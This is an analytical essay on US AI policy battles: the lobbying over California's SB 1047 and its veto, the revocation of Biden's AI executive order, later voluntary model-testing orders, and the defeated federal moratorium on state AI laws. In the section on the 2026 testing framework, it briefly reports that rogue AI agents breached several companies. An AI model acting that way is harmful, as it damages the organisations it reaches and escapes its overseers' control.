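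Eight House Democrats from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed. Several represented Silicon Valley. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had already written to Wiener that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also thought it was too early to require safety tests because the federal government was still working out how to do them. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li the next day and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Pelosi represented San Francisco, and many people expected Wiener to run for her seat, possibly against her daughter. Nobody has shown that this influenced Pelosi's view of the bill, and her colleagues from other districts opposed it without that motive.

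OpenAI was the last to join the opposition. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter on 21 August that Washington should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that the bill could drive companies and engineers out of California. Wiener pointed out that Kwon had not criticized any specific provision. OpenAI's position was formally consistent, since Altman had asked Congress, not a state, for regulation in 2023. But Congress had not passed any such regulation, and the bill would have imposed immediate costs on OpenAI.

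### The votes

Opposition in the legislature appeared late, according to FastDemocracy's copy of the official bill history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Body | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
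| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the amended text | 30 | 9 |

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 members in favor and 16 against by name, though some news reports gave other totals. Another 15 did not vote. Only the Senate held two floor votes on the bill. Between May and August, the bill lost only two yes votes there while the noes rose from one to nine, so most of the new opponents had probably abstained the first time.

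They voted against a weaker bill than the one they had let pass in May. If their main concern had been how strict the bill was, the August amendments should have won some of them over. But the campaign against the bill had grown since May, and the August vote mattered more because the bill was about to reach the governor.

Opposition in the Assembly came from both parties. Nine of the 16 members who voted no were Republicans and seven were Democrats, including Evan Low, whose district was in Silicon Valley. Two Republicans voted yes.

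Legislators were clearly willing to regulate AI. On the day of its divided vote on SB 1047, the Assembly approved two other AI bills by 73 votes to none. SB 942 required large AI companies to help people detect images their systems had made, and AB 2602 protected performers from contracts that gave away digital copies of them. The comparison does not show whether the talk of catastrophe or the cost made SB 1047 harder to pass, because the other bills were also much cheaper to comply with and did not make anyone liable for a disaster.

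### New opponents or old ones?

Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the founders of Alliance for the Future formed the core of the campaign and had been arguing against strict safety rules before the bill existed.

SB 1047 also drew opponents from outside the earlier group. Li and the House Democrats favored some regulation of AI, and Lofgren had long wanted tougher privacy law. Google and OpenAI had taken part in the safety discussions of 2023. Most of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter had probably never lobbied before. The bill gave all of them a reason to act together and gave the earlier opponents some more respectable allies.

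The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement, so talk of extinction can hardly be why OpenAI and Google joined the campaign. They objected once a legislature proposed to make them liable in court for the risk, as one would expect if binding rules cause opposition whatever the tone. Lofgren's letter is better evidence for the other explanation, that talk of extinction itself provoked opposition. She objected to the bill's focus on extreme scenarios, much as researchers on bias had objected to the pause letter. A bill that began with present harms might have had her support, though it is less clear that it would have had Meta's or Andreessen Horowitz's.

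The timing of the late opposition also suggests that Wiener gained little by moderating the bill. He announced his largest concessions on 15 August. The eight House members asked for a veto that day, Pelosi criticized the bill the next day, and OpenAI's letter followed within a week. Some of these critics may have been responding to an older version. But Anthropic was the only prominent AI company to move toward the bill after the amendments.

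### Who supported it

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill with Encode, then a youth-led advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action, which mainly works on poverty and corporate power. Economic Security California Action was interested in a different part of the bill, a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. This made the coalition a little broader than its critics described, though the safety groups made most of the arguments for the main provisions.

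Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill. Hinton had left Google the previous year and Bengio worked at a university, so neither had an obvious commercial reason to support it.

Anthropic changed its position. In July it told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It asked him to drop the new state agency and to punish companies for harm they caused, not for failing to follow detailed rules beforehand. Some safety advocates thought Anthropic was trying to weaken the bill, as its competitors were. After Wiener accepted many of the changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company wasn't certain of this. Anthropic never fully endorsed the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have had to comply with it, so commercial exposure alone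 can't explain why they took different sides on the same day.

Elon Musk said on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill, though he called the decision a "tough call". The bill might soon have covered models that his company xAI was training, so it could have imposed costs on his own business as well as on OpenAI, which he was suing. Musk had signed the pause letter and had been calling for AI regulation for years, so his position was consistent with both his earlier statements and his rivalry with OpenAI.

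SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, urged Newsom to sign the bill, as did the National Organization for Women and more than 120 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill. The union had gone on strike the year before, partly over studios' use of AI, and it had its own bills about digital copies of actors. SB 1047 did nothing for actors' pay or likenesses. The union's support suggests that distrust of AI companies was already strong enough for people to back a safety bill that offered them little directly.

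Some employees of the AI laboratories disagreed with their employers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for the June hearing, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier companies warn of risks from inequality and misinformation to loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They wrote it to demand protection for whistleblowers, which the bill included. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. The signatories were a small fraction of the companies' staff, but they had more to lose from signing than most supporters did.

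The committee's choice of opening also shows how the bill could seem to be about extinction, although its text was about weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

### Two polls, two questions

Polls found large majorities for or against the bill, depending on who wrote the question. In a July poll of Californians, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, said SB 1047 would require companies to test advanced AI for safety and hold them liable if they failed to take appropriate precautions and their models caused catastrophic harm. Given that description, 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it.

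The California Chamber of Commerce told people that the bill would create an agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying orders from "state bureaucrats". It added that some people expected companies and jobs to leave the state. After hearing this, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

The institute's question summarized the duties fairly but left out their cost and everything the opponents said. The chamber's question was one-sided and inaccurate. A first penalty could have reached $20 million only if the model had taken at least $200 million of computing to train, which no small startup could afford. Under the final text, the new board would have approved rules about which models the law covered, but would not have told anyone how to build them.

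Most people answering either question had probably heard little about SB 1047 before the interviewer described it. The polls suggest that voters liked the idea of safety tests and disliked the idea of bureaucrats fining startups. They are weak evidence that the public had firm views on this bill, so Newsom had little reason to fear that voters would punish him for signing or vetoing it.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

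Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener on the central point, that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He also rejected the view that the state had no role, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing, which was nearly the opposite of what OpenAI had argued a month earlier.

His main objection was that the bill regulated models according to their size. He argued that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that regulating only the large ones could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

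The point about small models has some merit. Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological data, because even a fairly small one might help someone design a pathogen. SB 1047 had no similar provision. But this is a reason to cover more models, which most of the bill's opponents would have liked even less. A governor who thought the bill too narrow could have signed it and asked the legislature to extend it.

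The complaint about high-risk settings is weaker. A rule based on settings works well for hiring or medical decisions, where the same error matters more in some settings than in others. It works less well for a general chatbot that could help somebody make a weapon, because that person would use the same service as everyone else. This is why the bill attached its duties to the model. A company whose model could draft emails and assist an attack would have needed one safety plan, not one for each function.

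thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, answered the message line by line and argued that the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That is a fair description of much of the final text, but it understates the liability, which was the part that companies disliked most. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) gave liability more weight in its summary, along with the ability to switch models off.

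Twelve days before the veto, Newsom told a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open source. This concern was much closer to the argument of Meta, Li and the investors, but it does not appear in the veto message. Perhaps he had come to find it less convincing, or perhaps he preferred to justify vetoing a safety bill on safety grounds.

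Lobbying is therefore a plausible partial explanation for the veto. The governor repeated one of the opponents' main arguments in public, and they had hired someone with access to him. But in May, before the investors' summer campaign was under way, he had warned that California could harm itself by regulating AI too much, so he may already have been receptive to the lobbyists' case.

Many people also suspected that Newsom was considering a run for president and wanted to keep the goodwill of technology donors. He probably did have presidential ambitions, but they were not a clear reason to veto the bill, because Hollywood is also a large source of Democratic money and many of its best-known names wanted him to sign. Pressure from his party is easier to document, since Pelosi and eight other House Democrats publicly opposed the bill. At the least, their criticism made vetoing a Democratic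 bill look less like siding with business.

Newsom vetoed roughly one in six of the bills that reached him that year, so a veto was not unusual in itself. Overriding his veto of SB 1047 would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there.

Newsom's stated reasons, the lobbying and the party's position all favored a veto, and no public evidence shows which was decisive. His veto message makes it less likely that he acted out of the contempt some opponents felt for "doomers". In it, he did not ridicule the fear of catastrophe or mention effective altruism, and he wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

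### What each side took from it

In a press release from Wiener's State Senate office, Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, said the bill had "inspired a national movement" and that its supporters were "just getting started". He was partly right. The campaign had brought actors, unions and laboratory employees into a cause whose supporters two years earlier had been mostly researchers and their donors. Legislators had also learned from it which provisions lost the most votes. Newsom asked Li and other experts to help design guardrails, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law from Wiener that relied on disclosure.

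Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". Newsom had not written anything like that, but the investors had learned that they could lose badly in a legislature and still win by persuading the governor. The bill had needed only his signature to become law, and it would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

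## The revocation of Biden's AI executive order

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 by signing another order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this alone, as Newsom could when he vetoed SB 1047. Trump had been promising the revocation since December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, and his stated reasons had little to do with the risks that worried AI safety advocates.

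### What the order did

Order 14110 mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies. The main exception was section 4.2, which put duties on private companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to comply.

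The order, as published in the Federal Register, required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, issued testing guidelines, companies had to include any results they already had on biological weapons, hacking, influence over events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

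Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster of that size running at full speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of the theoretical speed, so in practice it would take about a month. The government would therefore have known about any single cluster in the country that could train a reportable model within a few weeks, even if the owner had announced no plans to train one.

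The reporting requirements were the part of the order closest to what safety advocates had sought. The pause letter had called for governments to track large stocks of computing power, and the reports on computing clusters did that. The letter had also called for outside audits, but companies had to report only on their own tests, which was a weak substitute. The order contained no moratorium, no new regulator with power over developers, and no liability for harm. Its biosecurity measures also matched the interests of the movement's donors. Agencies that funded biological research would have to require researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences. On open-weight models, which effective accelerationists were anxious to protect, the order only required the Commerce Department to consult the public and write a report.

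Other parts of the order had different supporters. It directed the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law against discrimination by automated systems, and the Labor Department to publish principles for employers who use AI. It also told the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visas for AI experts. Another section encouraged agencies to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, data and computing power against smaller rivals, a goal close to what Andreessen Horowitz says it wants for startups.

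The agencies worked quickly. Raul and Mushka, in *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy*, wrote that developers of the most powerful systems already had to report, and that nine agencies had submitted assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the order had produced guidance on the government's own use of AI in areas such as benefits, and a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs. That October, the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had finished more than a hundred tasks on schedule. But a permanent rule on developers' reports was still a proposal that month, when the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) filed a formal comment asking the Commerce Department to withdraw it.

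### Objections to section 4.2

Organized opposition began the day Biden signed the order. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called it a "back-door regulatory scheme" in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. Two weeks later, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of Charles Koch's political network, requested records from government agencies on why Biden had used emergency powers (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI*, 2023). It sued for the records in January 2024, after the agencies failed to reply.

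Republican officials took up the same complaint. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) quoted Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota saying there was "not a national emergency" on AI. Rounds did not oppose all AI regulation, and was working with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation at the time. Utah's attorney general led a letter from 20 states to the commerce secretary, warning that the order could centralize control over AI, according to Fox News. At a hearing in March, Representative Nancy Mace cited the letter and called the reporting requirement executive overreach and "quite frankly, illegal", according to the House transcript. She said emergency powers over a permanent technology would have no natural end.

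Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, gave the most careful version of this argument at the hearing. In written testimony, Chilson (2024) accepted that the president could lawfully order much of what the document contained and called some of it advisable. He thought Biden's case was strongest for regulating the government's own use of AI, but he objected to section 4.2. He also told the committee that companies might deliberately keep their models below the threshold to avoid handing over sensitive data, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*. This seems unlikely, because a company ready to spend over $100 million training a model would be giving up a better product to avoid filing a report. The worry that trade secrets might leak from a government office was more reasonable.

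These critics attacked the part of the order that safety advocates valued most, but they objected to its being mandatory and to its legal basis, not to predictions about extinction. Most also belonged to organizations that routinely oppose new business regulation. So this stage of the opposition looks like the response a binding rule would have drawn no matter who sponsored it.

The complaint about emergency powers has some connection to the tone of the advocacy. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's slogan, that AI is "a reality, not an emergency", was a reply to people who had been describing AI as an emergency all year. But Biden also used the Defense Production Act because Congress had passed no other law that would have let him require the reports. He might have needed the same statute even if he had justified them entirely by the risk of hacking.

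### From Iowa to the platform

Trump made his promise at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* quotes him saying he would cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". He claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against people for their political speech, according to *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden’s executive order*, a report in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial.

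The order called for guidance on labeling and detecting AI-generated content but did not require anyone to remove political speech. It also listed the chilling of First Amendment rights among the dangers of misusing personal data. Trump was adding AI to an older dispute over how governments and social media companies deal with misinformation. Andreessen had made a similar connection that June when he complained about the "thought police".

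The rally took place 12 days before Ben Horowitz announced that Andreessen Horowitz would start funding candidates, and seven months before he and Andreessen endorsed Trump. Their endorsement therefore cannot have prompted the original pledge, though it may have helped to sustain it.

In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) adopted a platform that included the promise to repeal Biden's order. Republicans called the order "dangerous" and said it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". They said they would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". In the paragraph just before this one, they promised to end the Democrats' "Crypto crackdown". The platform committee approved the text on 8 July, and the convention adopted it a week later, the day before Andreessen and Horowitz released their podcast.

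Trump's allies were meanwhile drafting a replacement. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a plan for a series of large military AI projects and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". Staff of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft, although the institute said it was not an official position and the campaign disowned all such plans. The draft is therefore poor evidence of Trump's intentions, but better evidence of what people around him wanted. It still provided for testing AI, through "industry-led" agencies that would evaluate models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

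The same article described Trump's efforts to win over technology investors. He had appeared on their *All-In* podcast and attended a fundraiser at the home of David Sacks, one of its hosts and later his AI adviser. Some investors and startups had already complained that the order burdened innovation.

### Two orders in four days

Order 14148, published in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Order 14110 was the 59th item, between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's introduction blamed the previous administration for diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism". It did not mention AI, which appears in the document only in the title of Order 14110.

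Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, which dealt only with AI and treated Order 14110 as already revoked (Federal Register, 2025). It directed three White House officials, including the special adviser for AI and crypto, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct America's "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures. The officials also had 180 days to write an action plan.

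The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), lists the revocation among the new order's effects and describes Trump as "fulfilling his promise", although he had already revoked Biden's order on Monday as one item in a list of 78. Publicizing the revocation again suggests that the White House had an audience in mind that cared about this order in particular.

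### The reasons they gave

Trump and his party complained most consistently about speech and ideology. The Iowa pledge was about censorship, and one of the platform's two charges was that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". In Order 14179 Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In July 2025 he signed a further order, against political bias in the AI that federal agencies buy. Michigan Public (2025) reported that when he signed it, he told a Washington audience that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models. The complaint had some basis in Biden's order, which had a section on equity and civil rights. But that section was mostly about discrimination in areas such as criminal justice, not the opinions a chatbot should express, and safety advocates had not been its main supporters.

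The other official reason was the burden on innovation. The fact sheet accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". Since most of the order gave instructions to agencies, this charge can only really refer to section 4.2 and the rules that might have followed from it. "Control" exaggerated a duty to file reports that applied to only a few companies. NetChoice and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation had been using the same language since the autumn of 2023.

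Lobbyists and think tanks talked about China more openly than Trump's officials did. On the day Biden signed the order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said it would micromanage technologies that America needed for a "global race with China", according to Americans for Prosperity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also stressed Chinese competition, though Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order* shows that it wanted the United States to lead on a "risk-based" regulatory framework. Trump's staff did not cite competition with China when they explained the revocation. Order 14179 and its fact sheet refer to leadership and dominance without naming China, though a reader could easily infer it.

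None of these official texts discusses the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, let alone rejects it. Vice President JD Vance came closer to rejecting it on 11 February 2025, at the Paris summit in the international series begun at Bletchley Park. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He also made the same argument about regulatory capture as Andreessen, suggesting that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would mainly help that company.

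Vance's speech is the best evidence that the new administration was reacting against the safety movement itself. But he said he did not mean to dismiss every safety concern, and he spent much of the speech on European technology regulation and censorship. He also gave it three weeks after the revocation, so it cannot explain that decision.

### Ordinary reversal or special target?

New presidents routinely undo the other party's work, and the size of Trump's list makes this the simplest explanation for the revocation. Biden signed 162 executive orders. The list contains 67 of them, along with 11 memoranda, so an order picked at random had about a 41 percent chance of being included. Order 14110 was probably more likely than that to be included, because it declared that AI policy must advance equity and built on Biden's racial equity order of February 2023, which appears five places above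 it on the list. Trump would quite likely have revoked it even if no investor or lobbyist had complained.

But the list was selective, revoking 67 of Biden's orders and leaving the other 95 in place. On 14 January 2025, Biden had signed another AI order, 14141, to speed up the construction of data centers and power plants for AI (White House, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Trump's list omits it, although it includes a minor order from two days later. Hedger (2025), writing for NetChoice, was still asking the administration to rescind it in March, and Trump replaced it in July with his own order on data centers. The administration may have missed it when writing the list, but more likely it saw no hurry to revoke an order that helped the industry build.

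The Republican platform is stronger evidence that some people opposed Order 14110 in particular. It condemns Biden's policies on nearly everything, including the border, energy and schools, but this is the only executive order it singles out. AI was not a leading concern for most Republican voters in 2024, and it does not appear among the platform's 20 headline promises, so the paragraph on the order must have been included for a smaller group that cared a good deal.

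The wording doesn't identify that group. The position next to cryptocurrency suggests technology investors, whom Trump was courting that summer and who had grievances about both subjects. The references to free speech suit conservatives angry about content moderation, and Trump had made his promise to them first. An investor who disliked the reporting threshold and a voter who had heard that Biden was using AI to censor people could both have welcomed the sentence without having heard of the pause letter.

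The order's safety provisions probably drew the professional opposition, while its civil rights provisions and the dispute over censorship supplied the campaign material. Without section 4.2, the trade groups and attorneys general would have had little to fight, and Chilson would have approved of much of what remained. Trump could still have made his Iowa speech, which was not about reports on training runs. Without the equity section, the trade groups would have objected just as much, but the Republican Party would have found it harder to describe the order as left-wing.

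Thierer argues instead that Biden provoked the reaction by acting alone. He called the platform promise an "unsurprising backlash" in the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he said that Biden's order had "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan support for legislation. Rounds's work with Schumer shows that some bipartisan interest did exist. But Thierer had attacked the order on its merits the day it appeared, so he would presumably have disliked a statute with the same contents. SB 1047 went through a legislature and met fiercer opposition. Acting alone did make Biden's policy much easier to undo, because Trump would have needed Congress to repeal a law.

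### What survived and what came back

Agencies kept more of Biden's work than Trump's January 2025 orders suggested. Order 14179 directed the budget office to revise rather than abolish Biden's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The AI Safety Institute at NIST also survived, though the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center still had voluntary agreements with developers, and it continued to test their models for the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

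The administration published its action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It contained around 90 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure and international policy, according to O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Issues Executive Orders* (2025). Officials wanted to remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from NIST's guidelines on AI risk, and to encourage open-weight models. But they recommended that the government also evaluate frontier models for national security risks, fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Biden's order had included versions of the evaluations and the screening. Safety advocates could have supported much of this, though the plan did not impose reporting requirements on developers.

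The government moved further toward testing in 2026, as models became better at hacking. Axios (2026) reported that Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but called off the signing that day. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

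Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, presents the order as a major change of direction. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* also calls it a notable departure and attributes the change to the abilities of new models. Trump asked for more than Biden in one respect, since Biden's Order 14110 required reports about models but did not give officials the models before release. In most other respects he asked for less. Participation is voluntary, the tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control, and the order explicitly rules out any licensing requirement. These limits are consistent with his order against state AI laws the previous December.

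The negotiations over Order 14409 help show what provokes industry. The rejected draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The measure was voluntary, came from a friendly Republican administration, and had no equity section or talk of extinction, yet companies still tried to limit it. However, they bargained over its terms rather than campaigning to defeat it. The sponsor and tone may explain that, or perhaps companies had less reason to fight a request they were free to refuse.

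Officials finished the testing framework at the start of August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published it in September, so the public could not check what developers were supposed to do.

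## The campaign to block state AI laws

After Trump revoked Biden's executive order, most new binding rules on AI in the United States came from the states. Opponents of such rules had only narrowly stopped SB 1047. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) reports more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in state legislatures. Preemption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject, would let opponents block state rules through a single act of Congress instead of fighting them state by state.

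### From SB 1047 to a ten-year ban

Adam Thierer, who had attacked Biden's order on the day it appeared, proposed a "learning period" for AI in May 2024, while SB 1047 was moving through California's legislature. Tech Policy Press' *Why both sides are right and wrong about a moratorium* quotes his plan, which would have blocked new AI regulators, licensing schemes and "confusing" state laws. A month later, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, made a narrower case, with SB 1047 as their main example. They wanted to stop states from regulating how companies develop models, but would have let states regulate uses such as hiring. They objected that California, home to most of the laboratories, would be choosing how much risk to accept for people who could not vote there. They did not argue that "doomers" were wrong about the danger.

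This is a respectable argument for a federal law, but Congress had not passed one, and Ball and Rozenshtein suspected that it had deliberately chosen not to. Preemption would have imposed that choice on every state.

By early 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz were asking the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Google wanted a national framework in their place, and OpenAI wanted one that was "purely voluntary". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the House's AI task force, warned in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

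In May the House passed a budget bill that barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. States could still apply general laws that treated AI like any other technology. But the consumer group Public Citizen found that the moratorium would probably override more than 200 state laws, and 40 attorneys general warned that these included rules on sexual deepfakes, scam calls and software that sets rents.

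Supporters and critics disagreed about whether Congress had ever overridden state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. Obsolete found no real precedent. Frazier and Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, among other examples, but that law stopped states from imposing certain taxes and left them free to regulate the internet in other ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area.

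An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it but worried about looking greedy. The lobbyist may have preferred to blame somebody else. By the time of the Senate vote, Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) was calling the moratorium the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

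SB 1047 probably inspired the campaign, but the moratorium went far beyond what was needed to stop similar bills. Companies that objected only to rules based on fear of catastrophe could have asked for Ball and Rozenshtein's version. The moratorium also covered state laws on deepfakes and rents, which makes it look more like the work of companies that wanted fewer rules of every kind.

### Who defeated the moratorium

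Republicans had 53 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, so they put the moratorium in a budget bill that could pass with a simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, everything in such a bill must have a real effect on the budget, so Ted Cruz attached the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. A state that accepted any of this money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws or risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion program.

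The change undermined the original purpose, because a rich state could refuse the money and keep its laws. Montana and New York were due similar sums from the larger program, but Montana's came to 22 percent of its state budget and New York's to 0.3 percent. The states most likely to accept the money were rural and Republican, and already had little interest in regulating AI.

All 47 Democrats were likely to oppose the moratorium, so four Republicans could remove it. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the rebels. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the obvious fourth, and Cruz offered her a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But even exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so they might not have survived in court.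 Blackburn accepted the deal, dropped it a day later, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

That margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, written by a supporter of the moratorium, points out that Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted no, was voting against every amendment on principle, according to thezvi's post *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*. The contest had been over the votes of three or four Republicans.

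Conservative populists probably did most to decide the last of those votes. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that Mike Davis, an activist, told viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators about "AI amnesty" for big technology companies, and that he said he had texted Trump urging him to stay neutral. Woolf reports that Blackburn's deal fell apart after Bannon and others angrily contacted her office. The speed of her reversal fits the activists' account, though activists like to take credit for victories.

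State officials had made it much easier for a Republican to rebel. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, objected because her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for nearly two years. These officials were defending laws their states had already passed, and they would have done so even without a pause letter.

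Child-safety groups also opposed the moratorium, and their concern was the hardest for Cruz to address. He had to promise exemptions for laws protecting children to win Blackburn's support, and she said on the Senate floor that the states had protected children while Congress had not. The compromise might have held if child safety had not been an issue.

The AI safety groups played a smaller part. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Policy Network and the Future of Life Institute all worked against the moratorium. The institute's chief lobbyist, Jason Van Beek, had spent two decades as a Senate aide, yet he admitted that the provision's progress had surprised him. Some opponents shared the safety groups' concerns. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, and wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet". But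 she also mentioned states' rights in the same post, and there is little evidence that fear of extinction changed any senator's vote. Thierer blamed "the animus surrounding Big Tech" in his own party. That animus came largely from older disputes over social media and speech.

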